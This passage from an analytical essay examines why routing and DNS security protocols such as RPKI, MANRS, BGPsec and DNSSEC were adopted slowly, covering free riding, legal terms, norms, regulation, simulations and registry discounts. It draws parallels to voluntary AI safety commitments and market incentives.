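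Testart also interviewed 13 network operators closely involved in decisions about RPKI. One blamed unsigned blocks on "years and years of IP allocation and poor record keeping". Another had to persuade colleagues that signing was "not going to knock some people off the network". To help operators, Gouda and colleagues made a tool that lists the records a block needs and the organizations involved. APNIC's *ROA adoption barriers to practical planning tools* (2026) describes other tools that the research groups CAIDA and Internet2 began developing in October 2025 with US government funding.

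But Gouda and colleagues found that 47% of the unsigned IPv4 blocks needed minimal technical effort to sign. The holder had already activated RPKI and had not passed the block to a customer, and no smaller part of the block was routed separately. Ten organizations could have raised global coverage by 7% by signing their blocks. Complicated address arrangements cannot explain why these blocks remain unsigned. Free riding doesn't explain it well either, because a signature protects the signer's own addresses. More likely, the benefit seems too small for holders to make signing a priority. If so, a reminder from a customer or supplier will do more for these blocks than better planning tools.

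### Legal terms in North America

Lawyers created another obstacle but have since removed much of it. A network that checks routes needs a small file from each of the five regional registries so that its software can find and verify the records for each region. Four registries let software makers include their files. ARIN, the registry for the United States, Canada and part of the Caribbean, made each user download its file from ARIN's website under a separate contract. The contract included an indemnification clause, which required the user to cover ARIN's costs if somebody sued over that user's use of the service.

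For *Lowering Legal Barriers to RPKI Adoption* (2018), Yoo and Wishnick spent a year interviewing operators and lawyers about these terms. Many engineers had no authority to accept an indemnification clause without a legal review, so they needed one even to try route checking. Some never fetched the file. Yoo and Wishnick cite an estimate that 20% of the networks that checked routes left out ARIN's records, so a North American company that signed its addresses could still get less protection than a European one.

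Yoo and Wishnick thought the clause discouraged adoption but was not decisive. ARIN's members, including many of the internet's most important networks, had already signed a similar one to get their addresses. They also thought the network effect made small obstacles matter more. Removing obstacles also lowers the tipping point, so friction and the network effect can both explain slow adoption, and reducing friction may be the easiest way to deal with a network effect.

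ARIN changed its terms in stages. In 2016 it stopped requiring users to click to accept them, and in 2018 it let software makers collect acceptances during installation. In October 2019 it narrowed the indemnity to exclude claims caused by its own gross negligence or willful misconduct. In September 2022 it allowed anyone to distribute the file inside checking software. It also revised the agreement for holders of old addresses, which had required them to accept that the addresses were not their property. Yoo (2023), in *Progress Report on Legal Barriers to RPKI Adoption*, judged the property dispute resolved and the indemnity problem partly resolved, and noted that several software packages now included ARIN's file.

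The effect is hard to see in the signing figures. Among US networks outside the federal government, the share of routes with a valid signature rose from 8.4% in December 2019 to 35.8% in December 2023. The largest annual rise, 8.8 percentage points, came in 2021, before the agreement for old addresses changed, and the rise in 2023 was 6 points. The contract for checking software would affect these figures only indirectly. Canada, which uses the same registry, had signed 61% of its address space by 2024, against 35% in the United States. The comparison isn't perfect, because the United States has more of the old addresses, but ARIN's terms can't be the only reason for the lower US share.

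### MANRS and the force of a norm

Tools and contracts lower the cost of adopting, while a norm makes it embarrassing not to adopt. A group of network operators tried to create such a norm in 2014 with the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security, or MANRS. An internet provider that joins promises to stop its customers' false announcements from spreading, keep its contact details up to date, and register the routes it announces. It can register them through RPKI or in the Internet Routing Registry, an older set of databases with looser checks. Internet providers are encouraged but not required to filter traffic with forged source addresses. Content networks and cloud companies have a stricter list of commitments, which requires this filtering.

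The Internet Society ran the programme until January 2024, when the Global Cyber Alliance, another nonprofit, took over. The programme began with 13 operators and had more than 1,300 participants by June 2026, according to the Internet Society's *Highlights from the First MANRS Community Meeting of 2026* (2026).

*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent check of whether members kept the two promises about routes. It compared the routes visible to public monitoring stations in May 2022 with both kinds of register. MANRS's own standard requires internet providers to register 90% of the blocks they announce and content networks to register 100%. By that standard, 95% of the 849 provider networks and 18 of the 21 content networks kept the promise to register routes.

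That is less impressive than it sounds, because the older databases already cover nearly everyone. By the same test, 87% of non-members' address space was in order, against 98% of members'. The difference was much greater for RPKI, which the programme recommends but does not require:

| Measure, May 2022 | MANRS members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Announced address space covered by signed records | 58% | 30% |
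| Small networks whose blocks were all Valid | About 60% | About 25% |
| Medium-sized networks that passed on no Invalid routes | 91% | 92% |
| Large networks that passed on no Invalid routes | 46% | 36% |
| Worst large network: share of customer routes that broke the filtering rule | Under 15% | 41% |

Members did worse on the promise to filter. MANRS set no compliance threshold for internet providers, so Du and colleagues counted a network as fully compliant only if it passed on no customer routes that conflicted with the registers. They report that over 83% of members complied, but 347 of the 451 small members carried no routes for anyone else and so complied automatically. Among members with routes to filter, about 69% complied, and none of the 24 large ones did. Zero errors is a harsh standard for a network with hundreds of customers, and the typical large member broke the rule for only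 2.5% of customer routes. But large networks' filters protect the most people.

These figures also don't prove that joining changed anyone's behaviour. Careful networks may be more likely to join, and members choose which of their networks to enrol. Much of the rise in members' signing after 2020 came when Amazon, Cloudflare and other large companies entered through a new programme for content networks. The evidence on filtering forged source addresses is more discouraging. Du and colleagues cite 2019 work by Luckie, Beverly and others, who found no evidence that members were more likely than non-members to do this filtering. It is the nearly pure free-rider problem described earlier, and the norm seems to have had no effect on it.

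Some failures were simple mistakes, as the optimistic view would predict. Du and colleagues contacted six large MANRS members with faulty routes. Five replied, and two found the cause and fixed it. Two of the five had not known about the private monthly reports in which MANRS lists such faults for its members.

Public pressure has grown only slightly since then. In 2019 the Internet Society launched a website of compliance statistics, which The Register's *Mind your MANRS* (2019) described as naming and shaming. Du and colleagues noted, however, that the Society still declined to publish details of members' failures. Operators now have public ratings of Ready, Aspiring or Lagging. In the Internet Society's *Community Survey Results*, from early 2026, the 38 respondents wanted clearer rules and better audits but showed little demand for stricter requirements. They slightly preferred letting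 rule-breaking members leave voluntarily or stay listed with bad publicity.

The organizers intend MANRS as a minimum that most networks could meet, arguing that broad adoption of basic measures would prevent more incidents than excellent practice by a few. The programme is far from that breadth, with 1,300 participants compared with tens of thousands of networks, and its monthly growth has flattened. SIDN Labs, the research arm of the Dutch domain registry, concluded that many organizations lack enough incentive to join.

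### The case against regulating BGP

In April 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, hinted that it might impose rules on routing security. The two nonprofits behind MANRS objected in *Ex Parte Comments of the Internet Society and the Global Cyber Alliance* (2024). They had an obvious stake in the voluntary approach, but they also made specific predictions, and later evidence bears on some of them.

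The nonprofits argued first that networks were already solving the problem. Signing by private US networks had more than quadrupled in four years, while less than 1% of the routes announced by federal government networks had a valid signature. The federal figure is embarrassing for a would-be regulator, but it also shows how little voluntary adoption achieves when an organization has no customers to lose. The nonprofits attributed the private sector's progress to "customer demand, peer pressure, and urging by the Commission". If the regulator's urging was part of the cause, that progress does not show what networks would do without a regulator.

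A proposed rule might lead companies to postpone spending until they knew what it required and whether it would survive in court. That June, the FCC proposed requiring providers to write plans and report on them. Worldwide growth does not seem to have slowed. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found that the number of IPv4 addresses covered by signed records grew by 10% in 2025, much as it had in 2024. This is weak evidence against the prediction, though, because a worldwide total could easily hide a pause in the United States.

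The nonprofits also warned that rules would "freeze" a changing technology, and that many networks would do only what the law required. The objection has some merit. ASPA is a newer kind of signed record that lists a network's upstream providers and helps others spot impossible paths. The number of networks using it rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, and a rule written in 2024 around route signing would probably have left it out. But ASPA builds on RPKI, so a duty to sign routes would have prepared networks for it. Route signing was also hardly experimental in 2024. *RPKI: Not Perfect But Good Enough* (2024) notes that a White House roadmap of that year called RPKI "a mature, ready-to-implement approach". The objection is much stronger against a rule that names a particular technology than against one that requires networks to keep up with current practice.

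Small providers might struggle with the cost of compliance, especially in rural areas where volunteers run some networks. Many small networks need only one or two records, so a duty to sign would be a small burden. Checking takes more work and, for a network with a single supplier, does little for anyone else, so a regulator could require small networks to sign but exempt them from checking. The nonprofits said a general exemption would make small networks even less likely to act, but more than half of those networks had signed nothing anyway.

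They also argued that other governments would follow the FCC and write rules that conflicted with its own, but they gave no example of an existing conflict. All five registries use the same standard, so a network that signed its routes to satisfy the FCC would also satisfy a similar EU rule. Conflict is more likely later, if governments respond to new weaknesses at different times and in different ways. Rules that refer to the international standard instead of copying it could reduce that risk.

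Morris and Polk (2024), in *The US FCC Signals a Dangerous New Course on BGP Security*, added that regulation would "severely undermine" cooperation among operators. MANRS grew by 12.5% in 2024, the year of the FCC's proposal, according to the Global Cyber Alliance's *MANRS Update* (2025). At the programme's meeting in June 2026, Nick Hilliard, one of the chairs, cited European regulation as a reason to cooperate, saying that if the industry did not define good standards, someone else would. The threat of rules seems to have helped the voluntary effort at least as much as it hurt it, though actual rules could have a different effect.

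### A race to the top in AI

Anthropic has called its version of this argument a "race to the top". It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies. A developer that cannot release its next model until the safeguards are ready has a commercial reason to finish them quickly, so competition would push companies to solve safety problems. A good policy might also attract customers and staff, which would give other companies a reason to copy it.

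Companies did copy one another, but most of those that published frameworks had promised to do so at the Seoul summit, and many waited until close to the deadline that governments had helped to set. As with routing, it is difficult to separate the effect of a norm from that of pressure from officials.

Wildeford gives the fullest argument for letting such frameworks develop before writing laws. Wildeford argues that individual companies try out policies, groups of companies turn them into joint commitments, and the parts that work become industry practice and eventually law. Voluntary commitments are therefore "a crucial stage in a well-established process". Regulators who skip this stage have to guess which tests and safeguards will work, and a rule based on a bad guess can remain in law. Wildeford cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews can delay clean-energy projects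 for years.

Developers would also face legal risk in the meantime. After a political consultant used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage voters, the FCC fined him $6 million under a 1991 law. Wildeford also draws on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung on negligence. Courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do. Once most developers test their models for a certain danger, one that doesn't may be liable for the resulting harm, even if it never promised to test. In the tipping-point model, this liability is a penalty for not adopting, and it grows as the practice spreads.

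The worry about premature rules is more convincing for AI than it was for routing. By 2024, engineers had agreed for more than a decade on how to sign and check a route. There is no comparable agreement on how to measure whether a model is too dangerous to release, and Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its own policy. A law based on the first version would have required companies to keep following an early guess.

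However, gradual improvement takes time and requires mistakes to be survivable. Wildeford doubts that either condition will hold for AI, since models can go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years, and one failure could do harm worldwide. Small networks trailed large ones in route signing by a year or two, which led to some avoidable hijacks. The same lag among AI developers could span several generations of models. Wildeford wants governments to support voluntary commitments and not rush to regulate, but for these reasons still expects that binding rules will be needed.

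The experience of MANRS suggests which AI promises companies are likely to keep voluntarily. Its members registered their routes, which is cheap and protects their own traffic, far more reliably than they filtered out their customers' incorrect route announcements. Publishing a safety framework is similar to registering routes, since it costs little and improves a company's reputation. Testing is more expensive, but shared methods and better tools can reduce the cost, as they did for signing. But most of the cost of holding back a finished model is lost revenue, which a better tool reduces only if it gets the safeguards ready sooner.

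## The view that a few large adopters decide the outcome

The explanations based on free riding and falling costs both focus on how adoption affects an ordinary network. But networks are very unequal. About 85% of them have no customers of their own, and only about 1% of internet providers serve more than 100 of these edge networks. If the best-connected providers adopted first, the rest might have to follow, even if they cared little about security.

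*Let the Market Drive Deployment* (Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, 2011) gives the fullest version of this argument. It proposes a plan for spreading path security (BGPsec and similar protocols), which protects a route only if every network along it has adopted it. The plan relies on providers' desire for traffic, not their concern about attacks. Many providers charge by volume, so they earn more when they carry more traffic. Path security can change the routes traffic takes, so a provider could adopt it to take business from a rival.

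### A tie between two routes

Suppose a large network has already adopted path security and sends 10 units of traffic a day to an online shop. The shop buys service from two rival providers, A and B, and pays whichever one delivers the traffic. The two routes are equally long and cost the large network the same, so it uses its ordinary tie-break (perhaps which exit is nearer), which favours A. Each provider carries 100 units a day, and A's 100 include the 10 bound for the shop.

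An additional rule is that an adopter facing a tie picks the secure route. If both routes are secure, or neither is, the ordinary tie-break still applies. A provider adopts if doing so would raise its traffic by more than 5%, a threshold that represents the cost of adopting. A provider that adopts also signs the shop's routes.

| Stage | Who delivers the shop's traffic | A's traffic | B's traffic |
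|---|---|---|---|
| Neither provider has adopted | A | 100 | 100 |
| B adopts | B | 90 | 110 |
| A adopts too | A | 100 | 100 |

B adopts first because doing so raises its traffic by 10%. A then adopts to bring its own traffic from 90 back to 100, an 11% gain. Both end up with the traffic they started with, and both have paid to adopt. But the shop now has a secure route, although neither provider was trying to give it one.

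Small changes would break the mechanism. If adopting required a gain of 15%, B would stay out and A would have nothing to respond to. If A's route were one network shorter, there would be no tie. If the shop bought service only from A, A could ignore security. If the large network had not adopted, no route from it could be secure, so B would gain nothing by going first.

The cost also has to be mostly one-time. Once both providers have adopted, A gets the shop's traffic anyway, so B's upkeep earns it nothing from this customer. If B dropped out to save money, A could drop out too, and B could then win the traffic by adopting again. In Gill and colleagues' model, the cost only discourages providers from changing their decision, so this particular cycle cannot arise, although others can.

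### The simulated internet

Gill and colleagues ran such contests on a map of about 36,000 networks from December 2010, some 6,000 of them internet providers. The simulation moves in rounds. Each provider compares the customer traffic it carries now, u, with the traffic it would carry if it alone changed its choice, u′, and changes if

u′ > (1 + θ) × u

The threshold θ is the cost of adopting as a share of the provider's profit from customers' traffic. Providers look only one round ahead. A provider that adopts also gives its edge customers a lightweight version of the protocol, which lets them sign their own routes but does not check anyone else's. Content companies such as Google earn nothing by carrying traffic for others, so in the model they adopt only if an outsider persuades or pays them.

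The main simulation set θ at 5% and began with five content companies (Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai and Limelight) and five large transit networks (Sprint, Verizon, AT&T, Level 3 and Cogent) as early adopters. In the first round 548 providers adopted, and their customers' upgrades brought the total to more than 5,000 networks. Hundreds more providers adopted in each of the next rounds. Adoption had nearly stopped after round 17, until one large network adopted in round 25 and set off a last surge of 436 networks. By the end, 85% of networks had adopted, including 80% of providers, and 65% of all paths were secure.

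One contest in the simulation closely resembles the shop example. Sprint could reach a small network through either AS8359 or AS13789, and at first used AS8359. AS13789 adopted early to win that traffic. By round 4, AS8359 had lost 3% of its original traffic in contests like this one, and it adopted too. Its traffic jumped to more than 125% of the original level, but the gain had disappeared by about round 15, when 60% of providers were secure and security no longer set anyone apart. Only 8% of providers finished with traffic more than 5% above their starting level. Those that never adopted finished an average of 13% below theirs, so even a provider that knew the gain would fade would have done better to adopt.

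Adoption spread in the simulation even though only a fifth of the choices were ties between equally good routes. The results barely changed when edge networks ignored security completely. Gill and colleagues calculated that adoption could spread even if security affected just 3.5% of routing decisions.

### Where adoption stalled or reversed

How much the choice of early adopters mattered depended on the cost. With θ below 5%, about 85% of networks adopted from almost any starting group. At 10% or more, the choice became critical, and the five best-connected networks brought in far more others than 200 random ones did. At 50%, starting with the 200 best-connected networks still led to 53% adoption, but only about 4% of those adopters joined because of market pressure. The rest were edge networks that had received the lightweight version from their providers.

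First movers decide the outcome only when the cost of adopting is in a middle range. When adopting is cheap, competition spreads the protocol from nearly any set of first movers. When it is very expensive, large adopters get their own customers to adopt, but not their rivals.

Being a famous company did not help much either. When the five content companies produced 10% of all traffic, the protocol spread about as far with them as early adopters as it did with none. The five transit networks carried two to nine times as much traffic as the content companies produced, and were much more effective early adopters. The content companies matched them only when Gill and colleagues assumed that they produced a far larger share of traffic. Influence came mostly from carrying traffic between other networks and their customers.

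About 1,000 providers never adopted in any simulation. They were mostly small, and their customers usually had no other supplier, so no rival could use security to take their traffic.

Some adopters even had a reason to switch security off. In one simulated case, the Indian telecoms company AS4755, Akamai and the transit network NTT had all adopted security. Akamai therefore sent traffic for 24 of AS4755's customers along a secure route through NTT, which was AS4755's supplier and paid it nothing. If AS4755 switched security off, Akamai's ordinary tie-break would instead choose a route through one of AS4755's paying customers, and AS4755 would be paid for the traffic.

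The company would gain only 0.5% overall, far below a 5% threshold. But it could switch security off for those 24 customers alone, and at least 10% of providers could end up in a position where switching off for some destination would earn them more money. Gill and colleagues also proved that a group of providers might keep switching security on and off forever. Both problems arise only when providers earn money on traffic that arrives from their customers. If they earn it on traffic delivered to their customers, as in the example of the shop, an adopter never gains by switching off.

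### Who controls whom

In September 2011 Randy Bush, an engineer who helped write the RPKI standards, attacked this work on the NANOG mailing list. Bush argued that traffic between providers often costs more than it earns, so providers are more likely to shed it than to take it from competitors. Goldberg and Schapira replied in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics* (Goldberg, 2011), which reused Bush's title. They accepted that some providers lose money on carrying traffic. The strategy only requires that most providers earn some of their revenue that way. Goldberg and Schapira also repeated that their model could not predict how adoption would go.

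Bush's main objection was that RPKI would shift power to the regional registries by replacing trust between operators with records the registries control. The Internet Governance Project, which studies how institutions run the internet, took up this point. It argued that RPKI changes the incentives of every organization involved by linking address allocation to routing, so providers' revenue alone cannot explain adoption. For the group, the issue was "who has hierarchical control over whom?" It suspected that the US government and the existing governance bodies preferred not to draw attention to that question because they wanted to keep the present arrangements.

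Gill and colleagues took the registries' role as given and asked only how to spread a protocol once somebody had decided to spread it. Their model can partly represent a provider's distrust of the registries by giving that provider a higher θ. But θ is a fixed threshold, and this distrust should grow as adoption spreads, because a registry can do more damage by changing its records when more networks act on them. Goldberg wrote that other motives "can only aid" deployment, which is wrong for a motive that discourages it.

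For route signing, at least, the fear was not decisive, since most address blocks now have signed records under the same five registries.

Control also matters for the strategy, because somebody has to recruit the early adopters and establish the tie-break. Gill and colleagues wanted internet standards to require the tie-break and suggested that governments make their own network suppliers go first. Lychev and colleagues noted that the BGPsec standard instead left each network to decide how much weight to give security. That may have mattered little, because 71% of operators in the survey they used would have ranked security at least high enough to break ties.

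The larger problem is that adoption never started. APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025) reports that no network was using BGPsec in production eight years after its standardization. The engineers who tested it knew of no hardware router that supported it, and some of the experimental programs crashed or dropped the connection when they received another program's messages. Large networks could not have led the way without routers that supported the protocol. BGPsec's history therefore neither confirms nor refutes the model, but it does show that networks need working routers and software before competition can begin.

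Goldberg and Schapira also co-authored the later study by Lychev and colleagues, which found that the largest transit networks are good at spreading path security but get almost no protection from it while operators rank security below cost. Starting instead with 13 large networks from the next tier down did better, but still improved the adopters' security by only about 1 percentage point. Choosing early adopters to maximize the total number of adopters can therefore mean choosing the wrong ones for security.

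### Sherman on private influence

*The Politics of Internet Security* (Sherman, 2020), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reached a similar view without a model. It argues that internet providers, content networks and cloud companies now shape the internet more than governments do, and that American companies have an especially large influence. It quotes Job Snijders, then an engineer at NTT, who said that "only a small specific group of densely connected organizations" still had to adopt RPKI for billions of users to benefit.

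Snijders's point holds even if no one follows the leaders, because a transit network that rejects false routes also shields the networks behind it, whether or not they check routes themselves. SIDN likewise argues that adoption by small networks matters less now that all the backbone providers check routes. On this version of the view, large adopters decide the outcome by making free riding harmless. This argument works for route checking but much less well for BGPsec.

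Sherman also explained why large companies had not made full use of their influence. Telecoms companies might say in private that they supported better routing security, but they would not act unless others did. They spent more readily on speed and reliability, feared that a fault in RPKI would interrupt traffic, and objected to ARIN's terms on liability. In June 2019 Verizon, which had not put available safeguards in place, accepted faulty routes that sent traffic for Amazon, Facebook and Cloudflare through two small American companies for about two hours. Verizon was one of the ten early adopters in the simulation, so a company well placed to influence others may still lack the motive to act.

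Sherman's main remedy was to write routing and naming security into the US government's purchasing rules, starting with the four departments that spent most on information technology: Defense, Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Sherman said a change by "a few big players" would make it easier for smaller operators to act. Sherman offered no test of that claim, but the proposal closely matches how Gill and colleagues wanted governments to start the competition.

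### What the view predicts for AI

In AI, a few developers, cloud companies and large buyers could set terms for the rest. The simulation suggests that those standing between developers and their customers would have the most influence. A cloud platform or a government purchasing department could favour safer models without building any itself. Developers would then compete to meet its terms, because the first to do so would gain business for a while and those that held out would keep losing it.

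Microsoft has built something close to a tie-break. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) describes a chart on the company's cloud platform that lets customers find the safest model at a given level of quality. The safety score comes from HarmBench, a test of how often hostile prompts get a model to produce harmful material, such as help with cybercrime or weapons. The chart informs customers but leaves the choice to them. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note*, the company evaluates only the models it sells directly, which excludes others on the platform, such as Anthropic's.

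Customers can prefer the safer supplier only if they know which one it is. A router can verify a signature, but no comparable check exists for a model. Liu concedes that no open benchmark covers the full range of safety and that existing ones can overestimate or underestimate it. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) addresses the problem that people often cannot tell whether an AI system is reliable before they commit to it. Drawing on a user study of a simulated market with good and bad systems, it argues that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption, provided that a low rating reliably identifies the bad systems. That study concerned accuracy, which customers may eventually judge for themselves, but they cannot do the same for how well a developer guards its model weights.

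Customers would also have to suffer the harm themselves or answer to someone who does. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells AI access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies pay for such errors, so an agency that reduces them has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's total profit. The developer may still invest too little, because its fees do not capture all the value of a safer AI model. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, and some other harms fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent, where the product's price does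 not reflect the harm to victims.

The competing models would also have to be nearly equal in other respects. In the shop example, the secure route was as cheap and as short as the other one, so the large network gave up nothing by choosing it. A safeguard that makes a model slower, more expensive or more likely to refuse legitimate requests can end that near equality. Customers also need a realistic alternative. A company that has built its products around one developer's model resembles the edge networks with a single supplier, where the supplier never adopted the security protocol.

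If these conditions hold, the view predicts that cheap and visible practices will spread quickly once large buyers ask for them. Independent testing and published results are good candidates. The view also predicts that a developer might keep its safeguards for customers who demand them and drop them for those who prefer fewer restrictions, much as a provider could switch security off for 24 destinations and keep it for the rest.

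The promise to withhold a dangerous model fits the mechanism worst, because a customer cannot choose a model that its developer has not released. To reward that restraint, large buyers would have to turn down a rival's better model and wait, which is a much greater sacrifice than choosing the safer developer when two models are otherwise equal.

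## Does the adopter gain from adopting?

The free-riding explanation depends on adopters getting back less than they put in. Comparing the two halves of each protocol, signing and checking, can test this because they benefit different people. A network that signs its routes protects its own addresses, while much of the benefit of checking goes to others. If networks adopt mainly for their own benefit, signing should spread faster than checking.

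In routing it has. In DNSSEC, where signing likewise protects the signer's own name, checking is far ahead:

| Protocol | Signing | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| RPKI, February 2026 | 60.3% of IPv4 routes are Valid | 26.6% of test locations are behind a network that checks |
| DNSSEC, 2025 | 7% of domains have a complete chain of signatures | 36% of lookups go through a resolver that checks |

The routing figures come from APNIC Blog's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) and the DNSSEC figures from APNIC.

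### What the routing figures count

The RPKI signing figure counts routes, so a route to 256 addresses counts as much as a route to a million. Another 37.7% of routes had no record to match, and 2.0% were Invalid. IPinfo's figure from September 2026 is higher, at 70.3%. The Valid share had risen by only about six points in the year to February, so seven months of growth would not explain the difference. The two sources probably count routes differently.

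To produce the checking figure, APNIC's researchers test whether a user's computer can reach an address whose only route is Invalid. If it can't, some network along the way has rejected the route, though not necessarily the computer's own network. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many networks check, and APNIC Blog notes that a whole economy's score can climb rapidly once a few large transit networks start filtering.

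Counting organizations on both sides gives a fairer comparison. By early 2025, about 49% of organizations that held addresses directly from a registry had signed for at least one block, while just over 27% of networks rejected false routes in 2023. The years differ and one signed block is a low bar, but signing is still more common than checking. In Indonesia, records now cover about 90% of IPv4 routes, but checking protects only about 22% of test locations.

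The gap may also have causes other than free riding. According to the APNIC Blog, operators sign first because the risk is low, the benefit is clear and the tools work well. They put off checking because they fear dropping legitimate traffic, their customers' records are incomplete, and older internal systems get in the way. These obstacles would delay checking even if the network that checked kept all of the benefit. The routing figures therefore fit the private-gain theory about as well as they fit the view that ordinary obstacles hold adoption back.

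### Why DNSSEC reverses the order

Part of the reversal comes from who makes the decision. As CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* points out, the 36% largely reflects which resolver an internet provider gives its customers, while the 7% reflects what domain operators chose. One resolver operator can switch on checking for millions of people. When the Dutch provider KPN did so in early 2020, the change covered 30–40% of the country's internet users, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*.

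Checking looks much less popular if we count companies instead of lookups. APNIC Blog's *Bang for buck* (2018), an economic analysis by Rene Bakker, reported that one in five Dutch access providers supported DNSSEC. About one in ten Dutch registrars, the companies that sell domain names, signed domains by default. Some of those registrars were very large, so 49% of Dutch domains had signatures, while only about 22% of lookups went through a resolver that checked them.

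Bakker thought that neither signing domains with DNSSEC nor validating the signatures paid off financially. Domain holders pay for signing, but their visitors benefit, and holders rarely know whether their domain is signed. A typical unsigned Dutch domain cost about €4 a year, while registrars that signed by default charged between €7.49 and €30. Some of those registrars sold to wealthier customers, so DNSSEC does not explain the whole difference. KPN charged an extra €20 a year for signing.

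Access providers had even less reason to act. A large one would have to spend €200,000–300,000 on checking signatures, mostly to train staff and change procedures, and could not charge customers more. When faulty signatures make a site unreachable, the provider's customers phone its helpdesk, and each call costs about €50. CircleID reported that some users blamed Comcast, an early American adopter, when NASA botched a change of keys for nasa.gov in January 2012.

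Bakker concluded that access providers could only lose by checking and were unlikely to start in the near future. KPN, which together with one rival held 80–85% of the market, started less than two years later. The costs may have fallen by then, because errors that make signed domains unreachable had dropped from around 4% to 0.0012% after SIDN began monitoring them, so a provider could expect far fewer customer calls. There may also have been a network effect. The Norwegian registry, Norid, says its high share of signed domains encouraged internet providers to turn on checking, which reached 75% in Norway.

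The reversal would fit the theory if signing a domain were worth little to its holder, which seems to be the case. If fear of forgery drove signing, the organizations with the most to lose would sign most often, but CircleID's August 2026 check of 905 domains found signatures on 25% of those in financial services and 24% of those belonging to leading universities. Among sports brands, which sell a great deal online, the figure was 2.9%. SIDN Labs' *The state of .nl 2021* likewise found online shops particularly unlikely to sign, although a thief could profit from a convincing copy of a shop. Huston's point about TLS would explain this, because a website that already proves its identity through TLS gains little from a second proof. TLS cannot bring back traffic that a hijack has diverted, so signing a route keeps more of its value.

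This explanation is plausible, but it came after the figures were known and could have fit either order, so the figures are weak evidence for it. Price changes are more informative because a registry can use them to raise the private gain from signing without changing the protocol.

### Discounts in Sweden

The Swedish registry, .SE, signed its own zone in 2005, and from 2007 it let every domain holder sign, but few did. The registry then offered registrars a 2.5% discount on signed domains, which CircleID reported had almost no effect. The registry doubled the discount to 5% for any domain signed by the end of 2011, and the number of signed domains jumped from 4,299 to 171,650, according to Goldstein Report's *Number Of DNSSEC Signed .SE Domains Soars*.

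Nearly all of the increase came from one company, so the apparent threshold between 2.5% and 5% mostly reflects that firm's decision. Bert Hubert of PowerDNS, which makes software for signing domains, announced in January 2012 that the registrar Binero had used it to sign more than 165,000 domains, making up at least 97% of all signed Swedish names. A different firm might have signed at 2.5% or refused at 10%. The registry credited the increase to a campaign it had run with registrars.

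The registry planned a 7.5% discount for the next year and hoped to have 350,000 signed domains by the end of 2012, but the number fell to 150,900. .SE's *Annual Report 2012* attributed the fall to immature software, a lack of skills and too few tools for finding faults. According to .SE's *How do we do it?* (2014), the registry was by then offering 10 kronor off through its campaigns and helping one of its largest registrars overcome technical difficulties with mass signing.

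In September 2015 about 47% of Swedish domains were signed. In a CircleID retrospective (2015), the registry said it had paid registrars only for domains that answered queries properly, and had learned that "the carrot must be fairly juicy". There was very little signing in Sweden before registrars had a financial reason to do it, but the fall in 2012 suggests that money could not make up for poor tools.

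### The Dutch and Norwegian schemes

SIDN, the Dutch registry, faced the standoff that Ozment and Schechter had modelled, in which there is little reason to sign domains until others check signatures, and little reason to check until others sign. *DNSSEC for .nl* (Henneke, 2019) describes how SIDN first tried to raise awareness. It then found that some large registrars wanted to stand out, and that their main obstacle was the initial investment. SIDN decided to persuade a few of them and let the rest follow.

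From July 2012, SIDN paid registrars for each signed name. SIDN's *Annual accounts 2013* gives a rate of €0.07, apparently per quarter, since the registry paid out €453,000 that year on roughly 1.6 million names. Henneke's slides give a rate of €0.20 a year, with deductions for signing errors. At either rate, the payment was tiny for one domain but worthwhile for a registrar with several hundred thousand. SIDN had forecast about 937,000 signed names in the scheme's first phase, but the actual number was 1.5 million. Three registrars accounted for more than a million of them.

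The payment can't account for all of the adoption, because other things changed at the same time. The Dutch government put DNSSEC on a list of standards that public bodies must either adopt or give a reason for not adopting. PowerDNS began to support DNSSEC, and SIDN provided tools and instructions in Dutch.

From the start, Norway's registry offered registrars 10% off domains that stayed signed for a year, gave them free training, and made clear that they could sign without asking each holder. Within months of the launch in 2014, 54% of Norwegian domains were signed. The discount ran for two years, with a final bonus in December 2017, and the registry's chief executive later told SIDN that the share had stayed at that level. We would expect this if most of the cost came at the beginning, because a registrar whose software already signs automatically would save little by stopping.

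In July 2017, 52% of Dutch and 51% of Swedish domains were signed, compared with 0.8% of domains in the unsubsidized .com and 1.1% in .net and .org, also unsubsidized. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) attributes adoption in the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and the Czech Republic mainly to price incentives. These registries were also unusually active in other ways, and several wrote or funded DNSSEC software, so price doesn't explain the whole 50-point difference. But a subsidy of a few cents got low-margin registrars to sign domains when years of publicity had not.

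Similar payments did not increase checking. Henneke reported that telecoms companies were "too big to care about our incentives" and feared support calls. Henneke added that two major companies were each waiting for the other to start. To work, a payment has to be large compared with the adopter's costs and revenue, so one that is large for a registrar may be trivial for a national telecoms company.

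### What the discounts bought

Registrars that sign domains to earn a discount might do only what the discount requires. The 2018 paper *Economic incentives on DNSSEC deployment*, by van Rijswijk-Deij, Le and colleagues, tested this by comparing large operators, which earn a useful sum from a discount on each domain, with small ones, which earn almost nothing. The data covered every .nl and .se domain daily for more than a year, up to July 2017. The team presents the results in a talk, *DNSSEC Operational Practices*.

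| Measure, July 2017 | Large operators | Small operators |
|---|---|---|
| .nl domains signed (discount) | 62.9% | 8.5% |
| .se domains signed (discount) | 62.8% | 4.8% |
| .com domains signed (no discount) | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Signed .nl domains that changed keys as recommended | 8% | 39% |
| Signed .se domains that changed keys as recommended | 6% | 43% |

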